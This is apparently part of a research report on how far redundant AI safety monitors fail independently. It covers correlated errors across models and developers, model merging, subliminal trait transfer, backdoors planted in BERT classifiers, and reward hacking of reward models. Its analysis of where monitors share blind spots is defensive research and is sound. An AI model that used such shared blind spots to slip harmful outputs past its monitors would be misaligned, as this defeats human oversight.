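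These studies measured scores for ordinary answers. A monitor that gives slightly higher scores to the style of a model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model might still detect that model's dangerous actions, so a developer would have to measure directly how often the monitor misses them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A monitor can also pick up tendencies from the system if it trains on the system's outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An instruction tells a teacher model that it loves cats, the teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything except numbers. A student model without the instruction trains on these lists and then names "cat" as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and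 colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models but less consistently in open ones, and did not find it between models with independent starting points.

A little algebra shows why a common starting point matters. Let teacher and student both begin at θ₀, and let the teacher's trait come from a small move εd, where d is a direction in parameter space. If a model's output on input x changes at rate g(x) as its parameters change, the teacher's output on x differs from the student's by about ε g(x)·d. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of ε(g(x)·d) g(x). The part of this step along d is proportional to

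ε (g(x)·d)²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, related to the trait or not, therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it is in that respect. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the effect in much the same way: a small step with a positive component along d brings the student closer to the teacher. If the two models start from different points, the same direction may mean something else in the student, and the argument no longer applies.

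Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest with medium-sized LoRA adapters and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student model trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in training, and in 13% without it. Before training, the figure was 9%.

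Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model. Transfer also occurred without a common starting point, although sharing one made a large difference when students learned from number lists. The table counts the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and gives the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

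| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Among OLMo models, the median increase was 9.6 points when the teacher and student shared a pretrained model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points otherwise. Pairs with the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word.

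Most of these experiments used very small models and harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), other researchers have transferred misaligned behaviour in the same way. Filtering is also a weak defence. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia. A developer who trains a monitor on text or labels from the system it will watch could therefore pass on some of the system's tendencies, even after removing every visible trace of them. None of these experiments trained a monitor, so we don't know how many more bad outputs such a monitor would miss.

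## Does merging checkpoints remove shared failures?

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. A developer can avoid the extra compute by averaging the parameters of all five and running only the merged model. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues named such averages of fine-tuned models "model soups" in 2022. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached top places in public rankings.

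A merged model produces only one score, so a developer can't count how many checkpoints flag an output, take the worst score or look for disagreement. Suppose three monitors rate an output's suspiciousness at 0.90, 0.15 and 0.15, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. An ensemble that blocks an output when any member's score exceeds the threshold would block this one, but a merged model that produced the average score, 0.40, would let it through. A merged model is therefore one check, however many checkpoints went into it, though it may be a better check than any of them if merging removes some of their mistakes.

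### When a merged model behaves like an ensemble

If the members are close together in parameter space, the merged model's output is nearly the average of their outputs. Let θ̄ be the average of the members' parameters, and write member i as θ̄ + δᵢ, so that the δᵢ add up to zero. For a given input, the member's output is approximately

f(θ̄ + δᵢ) ≈ f(θ̄) + g·δᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ

where g measures how fast the output changes with each parameter and H measures how the output curves. Averaging over the members cancels the middle term, because the δᵢ add up to zero:

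average output ≈ f(θ̄) + ½ × (average of δᵢᵀHδᵢ)

To first order, merging checkpoints gives the same output as averaging their predictions. The gap between the two grows with the square of the checkpoints' distance from their average weights.

The toy network from earlier, which multiplies its input by u and then by v, shows how quickly the approximation fails as the networks get farther apart. Networks A and B both return the input unchanged, but their merged model multiplies it by 1.56. Two closer networks, one with u = 1.1 and v = 0.909 and the other with those values swapped, also return the input unchanged. Their merged model multiplies it by 1.009. The second pair is about 8 times closer together than the first, and its error is about 62 times smaller.

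Merging depends on linear mode connectivity, which shared pretraining usually provides. But Ito and colleagues merged very wide networks that had no shared training, though the merged model's scores matched the ensemble's less closely as the networks got narrower. The curvature term also depends on the input, so a merged model could match the ensemble on familiar inputs and differ from it on unfamiliar ones.

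### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Where the approximation holds, merging, like averaging predictions, shrinks each member's individual error but not the common-mode error. But averaging weights can suppress individual errors more strongly than averaging predictions does. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a simplified network in which one layer detects features of the input and a second turns them into a score. A feature affects the score only if both layers use it.

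Suppose one of five ensemble members has learned a feature. Averaging the five outputs reduces the feature's influence to a fifth. If the members have two layers, averaging their weights reduces the feature's strength to a fifth in each layer, so its influence falls to 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. In general, if a share s of the members has learned a feature, averaging outputs multiplies its influence by s, and averaging the weights of L-layer members multiplies it by s^L. A feature that every member has learned has s = 1, so it keeps its full influence however many layers or members there are.

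Merging helps when the rare feature is a memorised wrong label, but it also removes useful rare features. If only one of five monitors has learned to recognise a new kind of deception, an ensemble that flags an input if any member does would catch it. In the simplified network, the merged model would keep just 4% of that monitor's signal. The argument depends on features not overlapping and on each member learning a feature completely or not at all, so it suggests a tendency rather than predicting how real models will behave.

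Experiments on small language models show the same tendency. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained BERT models to classify film reviews and taught each one an artificial shortcut, such as using the order of two inserted marker words to decide the label. Averaging six models with six different shortcuts produced a model that lost nearly all of the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual models. When two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, their average kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and mostly lost the other two.

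Zaman and colleagues then tested memorisation. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, an older text generator, each on a different set of 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were in all three sets. Their memorisation score is 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorises more. On articles that only one model had seen, that model scored 0.22 and the merged model about 0.66, so merging undid much of the memorisation. On the shared articles, the score barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.24. Merging more models reduced memorisation of articles that only one had seen but increased it for the shared ones. Adding checkpoints to a merged monitor could likewise reinforce a mistake that all of them learned.

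However, they also found two models that behaved identically on a test of one shortcut but had learned different rules that happened to give the same answers there. Accuracy on that test dropped partway along the straight line between the models' weights. Merging may therefore remove a shared mistake if the members make it for different reasons. A developer who only counted joint failures before merging wouldn't know whether the reasons differed.

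### Weight-averaged reward models

The strongest case for merging safety checks comes from reward models. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model to judge summaries of Reddit posts, then averaged their weights. To make the models differ, they varied the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run, but this worked less well because the early checkpoints were inaccurate and the late ones were too similar to each other.

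On summaries from systems that had not produced the training data, merging two reward models gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging their scores in an ensemble, as the first-order argument predicts. The researchers then swapped a quarter of the training labels. The merged model agreed with the swapped labels less often than the ensemble did, so it had memorised fewer of them. It was slightly worse on correctly labelled training examples and better on the new summaries, though the accuracies there all lay within about one percentage point of each other for the pair they plotted.

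The differences were larger when a system optimised its summaries against the reward model. When a merge of six reward models chose the best of many summaries, its choices won up to 92.5% of comparisons against summaries chosen at random. In reinforcement learning, a system trained with the same merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Merging also delayed reward hacking. Quality, as scored by a larger control reward model with separate pretraining, rose for longer before it fell. Merging ten reward models instead of six delayed the fall further but did not raise the peak.

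An ensemble of two reward models did worse than a merge of two in these tests. Ramé and colleagues did not run larger ensembles because of the computation required, so their results don't show how a merge of six compares with an ensemble of six. The final win rates also have the same drawback as the gold scores of Coste and colleagues, because one large language model, PaLM-L, both labelled the training comparisons and determined the win rates.

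Randomly swapped labels are as favourable a test for merging as they were for prediction ensembles. But even random label errors may give the members a shared bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers swapped up to half of the labels used to train reward models. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half swapped, at which point the labels contained no information. If noisy labels push every member towards rewarding length, averaging their weights will preserve that bias.

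Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on summary length, the merged model probably will too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that averaging the weights of reward models did not stop a bias the models shared.

### Safety training

Most chat models go through safety training after pretraining, and merging can either weaken its effects or help restore them. The result seems to depend mainly on how many of the merged models had safety training.

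*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging instruction-tuned models with their base models, using a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. As the base model's share of the weights grew, the score on a test of toxic text fell and then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. This fits the pattern in the smaller experiments. Merging kept the hazardous knowledge that both models in each merge had from pretraining, but diluted the safer behaviour, which only the instruction-tuned model had.

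Merging can also repair damage from later fine-tuning. A safety-trained model can become less safe when a developer fine-tunes it for a new task, even on harmless data. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) proposes averaging the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. Across three language models, four tasks and two safety benchmarks, this preserved much of the original safety while improving performance on the new task. Both of the merged models had been through safety training, and only the fine-tuned one had the damage.

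The merging method also affects safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) compares ways of merging selected layers to restore safety after fine-tuning. Plain averaging and a close variant gave similar results. A third method, TIES, discards small parameter changes and resolves conflicts between increases and decreases to the same parameter. It improved safety for one model on school mathematics, but it worsened performance in the other experiments and increased harmfulness in some. A developer who merges monitors would therefore need to test the merged model, because the original monitors' test results may not apply to it.

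### Faults planted in some of the ingredients

A backdoor is a planted fault that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer when its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors give an unusually clean test of whether merging removes a fault, because researchers know exactly which models contain it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tested merging as a defence on four tasks. For each task, the researchers took five BERT classifiers with different backdoors and averaged them with one clean classifier. The table shows how often the triggers caused the wrong answer, averaged over the five backdoors.

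| Task | Faulty classifiers alone | All six merged | Clean classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| Offensive posts | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| News topics | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Matching questions to answers | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

The clean classifier sometimes misclassifies the altered inputs anyway, so its rates are above zero and give a rough lower limit. Merging brought the rates close to that limit on three tasks and within about 11 percentage points on the fourth. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed.

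The clean classifier was almost unnecessary. On film reviews, merging only the five faulty classifiers lowered the average rate to 25.5%. Arora and colleagues explain that each backdoor is in the minority because the other four classifiers don't have it. Averaging one faulty classifier with one clean one worked much less well, leaving rates between 35% and 66%. The defence was also weaker when the faulty classifier had trained for longer than the clean one.

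Each of these backdoors entered during fine-tuning and was in only one model. A fault inherited from the pretrained model would usually be in every classifier, not just a minority of them. Merging is most reliable for models with a common ancestor, but that ancestor is also the source of the faults they all share. Prediction ensembles don't need a common ancestor, because their members can have different architectures and pretraining.

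### Two merged models with ingredients in common

If a developer builds two merged models from the same checkpoints and uses them as separate checks, the checks also share those checkpoints' individual errors.

Suppose each merged model averages four checkpoints, two of which are in both. Treat a merged model's error as the average of its checkpoints' errors, as the first-order argument allows, and ignore common-mode error for now. If each checkpoint's individual error has variance 1 and is independent of the others, each average has variance 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4. The two shared checkpoints each add (1/4)² to the covariance, for a total of 1/8. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.5. For merged models with k₁ and k₂ ingredients, m of them in common, the same calculation gives

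correlation of individual errors = m / √(k₁k₂)

A model merged from four checkpoints also has a correlation of 0.5 with any one of them, because m = 1, k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 1. Keeping one of the original monitors as a second check on the merged model therefore adds less than it may seem to.

Common-mode error raises these correlations further. The next table uses the earlier example, in which each checkpoint's error has shared variance 0.4 and individual variance 0.6.

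| Two checks | Error correlation | Effective number | Variance of their average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single checkpoints | 0.40 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| Two merges of four, none in common | 0.73 | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Two merges of four, two in common | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.51 |
| The same merge twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Even with no ingredients in common, the two merged models' errors are much more strongly correlated than those of two single checkpoints, because merging has removed most of the individual error and most of what remains is shared. The merged models are still more accurate, as the last column shows, but adding a second merged model to the first helps little. When the two have two ingredients in common, adding the second reduces the variance only from 0.55 to 0.51.

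A developer who downloads merged models under different names can easily miss this kind of overlap. Unless the publishers list which checkpoints they merged, the developer can't calculate m and has to estimate the correlation from labelled examples.

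## Do models from different developers give more independence?

A developer who worries that several monitors inherited the same faults from one ancestor model can get the next monitor from another company. Models from different companies usually share no weights or training run, so they avoid the dependence that a shared ancestor adds. But they train on much of the same public text and use similar architectures and training methods.

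### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures, for each pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data are answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions in a public ranking on HuggingFace, a site that hosts open models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions in Stanford's Helm ranking.

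On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models with nothing in common could still agree more often than chance.

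Models from different companies were not always independent. A Google model and a model from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Pairing them would have given a developer little more than a single check.

In a regression, company, base architecture and accuracy also predicted agreement on wrong answers. On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and another 7.6 points higher if they also shared a base architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rose by 5.0 points on HuggingFace and 13.5 points on Helm. Sharing a company added only 2.2 points on Helm, so choosing two strong models there reduced independence more than choosing two models from one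 company.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key to judge the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

### A similarity measure that allows for chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

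observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all n options. The models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, and it can't exceed 1.

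Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with full confidence in every answer. Independent models would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, their CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Wrong answer keys may explain part of it, because they make accurate models appear to share mistakes.

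Better models can make fewer joint errors even if their errors are more similar. Two checks that each miss 20% of bad outputs, with an error correlation of 0.3, jointly miss 8.8%. If better models lower the miss rate to 5% and raise the correlation to 0.5, joint misses fall to 2.6%. But the second check now catches only 47.5% of what the first one misses, compared with 56% before.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Similarity predicted higher marks even when the two models came from different developers,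 so a monitor from another developer may still be lenient towards a system that makes the same mistakes.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. In the main test, the models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the task on which McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT. 100 people had also labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

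The error correlation averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. They all gave the same wrong label on 29 of those 51 pairs, so comparing their verdicts would have shown no disagreement. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, which could have prompted a review.

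Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. The last column of the table shows how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently.

| Task | Effective number | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
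| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every task, but finding the best judge requires labelled examples. On MNLI, the panel beat the nine judges' average of 67.5%, so it improved on a judge picked at random. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. Dropping Gemini raised it by 1.3 points, so including a judge from another company made the panel worse.

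Whether two judges came from the same family made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The correlation was 0.44 for the two OpenAI models and for the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the 2.09 for an average group of seven. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items, which fits the link between accuracy and similarity that Kim and Goel and their colleagues found.

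Measuring how often every model in a panel fails the same item can make the panel look more varied than it is. Chen measured this rate for 67 models and found that it was close to zero on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but not when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference, because if 67 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. A monitor that only passes or blocks has just two options, so even monitors that can't recognise a kind of deception may appear to catch each other's misses.

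### When people disagree too

Some of the shared errors in Kohli's test may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and 5 were in the third on which they disagreed least. On average, 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's label.

Ambiguity doesn't fully explain this. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Of the four tasks, RewardBench, which has fixed answers, had the lowest effective number of independent judges.

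Kohli's prediction for independent judges also adjusted for difficulty by grouping sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on MNLI. But human disagreement is a poor measure of difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, because a sentence pair that is easy for people can be hard for nearly every model. The small percentage therefore doesn't rule out shared difficulty as the main cause of the gap.

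People seem to be more independent judges than models. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each sentence pair and found they were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favours people because the right answer is whatever most of them chose, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct and couldn't lower their score.

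Forecasting avoids this problem because each event's outcome shows which answer was right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from other research, not from forecasts of the same events. The gap is probably smaller than it looks because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who always say 50% would therefore have identical errors even if they worked independently, so part of the 0.77 comes from the unpredictability of the events.

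### Within and across families

Other panels show a clearer advantage for mixing families. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon had language models check whether a product description supports a stated fact, such as a laptop stand being silver. They used seven models from different developers, each with three differently worded prompts, for a total of 21 judges. The error correlation was 0.53 within families, meaning between different prompts to the same model, and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

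Changing the developer helped more than changing the prompt. Three judges from three families were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The full panel also beat its best member, 95.2% to 92.1%, which Kohli's panel did not. But the labels favoured the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label that came with the synthetic data as correct whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 89% of products. An expert who checked 400 of those labels rejected 3% of them, so the panel's three-point lead may be partly an artefact of the labelling.

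*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar gap for 17 models that answer questions about images, with error correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, found that models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. The error correlation was 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

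Two developers' models can also look independent on one task and closely related on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the deviations of a Claude model and a Gemini model on 62 questions, while correlations among several other leading models were about 0.90. Yet Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, and their forecasting errors in Spiro's study had a correlation of 0.74. The model versions may differ across these studies, and with 62 questions the true value behind the 0.12 estimate could be as high as 0.36. Even so, a low correlation on one test is weak evidence that two monitors will fail separately on another.

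A model's writing may be a better guide to its independence than the company that developed it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. They measured how similar two models' answers were in structure by how much better the answers compressed together than apart, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. Pairs of models whose answers were less similar in structure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

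They then ranked all possible groups of five models by this measure. The 200 most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. When a single objection is enough to block an output, the failures that matter most are those where all five models are wrong. Selecting for variety reduced these by only 0.39 per 100 questions.

### Lower correlation with almost the same blind spot

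Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement directly by having 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims from five datasets. To compare families, they used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answer. For each claim, they asked the model whether it was true, appended "Yes" and then "No", and recorded the activations at the appended word. One kind of probe separates true from false claims along the line between the average activations for each group, and the other uses logistic regression.

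With the first kind, the error correlation fell from 0.36 for two models from the same family to 0.26 for two from different families. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Pairing models from different families can reduce the false agreement that comes from correlated errors while increasing the amount expected by chance from the two models' error rates. Two of the five families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse, so the next table leaves them out.

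| Probe and pairing | Error correlation | Overlap by chance | Overlap from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, same family | 0.364 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Averages, different families | 0.295 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.421 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.378 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

The correlation term makes up only about half of false agreement, so reducing it by a tenth or a fifth hardly changes the total. A small loss of accuracy can cancel that gain. If two checks each miss 21% of bad outputs, replacing one with a check that misses 25% leaves false agreement about the same, even if the correlation falls from 0.364 to 0.295. False agreement rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its models came from different families.

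Switching model families would help more with more accurate monitors. If two checks each miss 5% of bad outputs, correlation accounts for nearly all of their joint misses. Lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses by about a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, and the switch would be worthwhile if the new check missed less than about 8% of bad outputs. The small effect that Gorbett and colleagues found is partly due to the high error rates of their probes.

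### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models might reach the same wrong answer through different internal computations, so their probes could be more independent than their answers. To test this, Gorbett and colleagues compared the first kind of probe with the models' yes-or-no answers on the same claims. They adjusted the threshold so that each model's answers accepted as many claims as its probe did, because a check that accepts more claims also accepts more false ones.

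False agreement was 13.3% for answers and 9.1% for probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, which reduced chance overlap from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the error correlation was slightly higher for probes, at 0.28 against 0.25. Logistic probes showed the same pattern, with a larger rise in correlation.

The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. Sharing those examples could also have made the probes' errors more alike. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the examples, the correlation between logistic probes fell by 0.04, but false agreement stayed the same. A probe can still be a better monitor than the model's own answer, but adding probes on more models doesn't make the panel more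 independent.

### How much separate ancestry is worth

The next table converts the error correlations into the effective number for a panel of five, assuming that every pair of checks has the correlation found in the study.

| Study | Closely related checks | Five are worth | Less related checks | Five are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | One model, different prompts: 0.53 | 1.6 | Different families: 0.34 | 2.1 |
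| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | One model, repeated answers: 0.91 | 1.1 | Different models: 0.59 | 1.5 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Same family: 0.67 | 1.4 | Different families: 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Kohli | Same family: 0.44 | 1.8 | Different families: 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Same family: 0.36 | 2.0 | Different families: 0.26 | 2.5 |

Using models from different families adds about 0.1 to 0.5 of an independent check to a panel of five, so the panel is still worth at most 2.5. The family comparisons probably understate how much independence is lost when models share a pretrained ancestor, as members of a finetune ensemble do, because two models from one company may have been pretrained separately. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned from one ancestor had an error correlation of at least 0.74 on ordinary MNLI pairs, which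 makes five of them worth at most 1.3 independent checks. Kohli's panel of judges from different families, also tested on MNLI, is worth 2.0. The two tests aren't equivalent, since Kohli's sample included many ambiguous pairs and the judges were much larger models without special training for the task.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the cost of shared training directly, within a single family of small text models. They call the average loss of an ensemble's members minus the loss of their combined prediction the spread. It is zero when the members always agree. They forked copies from one run at different points and compared their spread with that of models trained separately from different seeds. If the copies share the first b of T units of training text, then

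share of the spread lost ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

Sharing the first 0.5% of training reduces the spread between models by about 8%, sharing half reduces it by 63%, and sharing 90% reduces it by 82%. LoRA adapters that branched off after 62.5% of the run had a quarter to half the spread of full copies forked at the same point, so by this formula they kept only about 8% to 15% of the spread from separate training. Spread measures how much models disagree about the next piece of text, not how often monitors miss the same bad output.

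Within one developer's models, separate pretraining preserves much of the disagreement that forks and adapters lose. Using models from another developer lowers error correlation further, but by a modest and unpredictable amount. None of these studies tests snapshots, finetune ensembles, pretrain ensembles and models from different developers on the same monitoring task, so the gains can't be compared directly.

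## How should redundant model checks be chosen, tested and counted?

Correlations between models vary so much from task to task that developers have to measure for themselves how often two monitors will fail together. Software engineers had the same problem decades ago when they tried to make critical systems safer by running several separately written programs side by side.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

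In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs all of them on every input and uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. If three programs fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, at least two of them should fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student worked alone to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have removed faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million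 inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code calculates that this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

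Four students had made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson later added, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two monitors could likewise miss the same output for different reasons, so a developer has to compare which outputs they miss as well as how they work.

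The missile task may exaggerate the dependence. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the task's specification joins many conditions with "or", so one true condition can hide a mistake in another. Suppose two programs independently make a mistake on a share e of inputs, and the mistake shows only on the share s of inputs where all the other conditions are false. Each program visibly fails at a rate of es, and both fail together at a rate of e²s, which is 1/s times the product of their visible failure rates. If s is 5%, joint failures are 20 times as common as independence predicts, even though the mistakes themselves are independent. However, Bishop also reports dependent failures in experiments with little scope for this effect.

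### Dependent versions can still help

In Knight and Leveson's experiment on N-version programming, an average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on only 0.004%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, put the improvement at 19-fold. The individual failure counts imply that it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. Voting therefore achieved only a small part of that gain, but it still removed about 95% of failures, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

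Les Hatton argued from such figures that three programs of ordinary quality can be a better buy than one very good program, and that the advantage grows as the programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. They cite a second experiment, in which researchers ran 20 programs under six conditions, including simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the condition, and helped least where the individual programs were most reliable. A developer who measures the benefit of extra monitors on one mix of inputs should therefore expect a different benefit on another.

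### The same experiment with AI-written programs

AI has made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each model for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

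The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the triangle has an obtuse angle. Switching coding tools didn't prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

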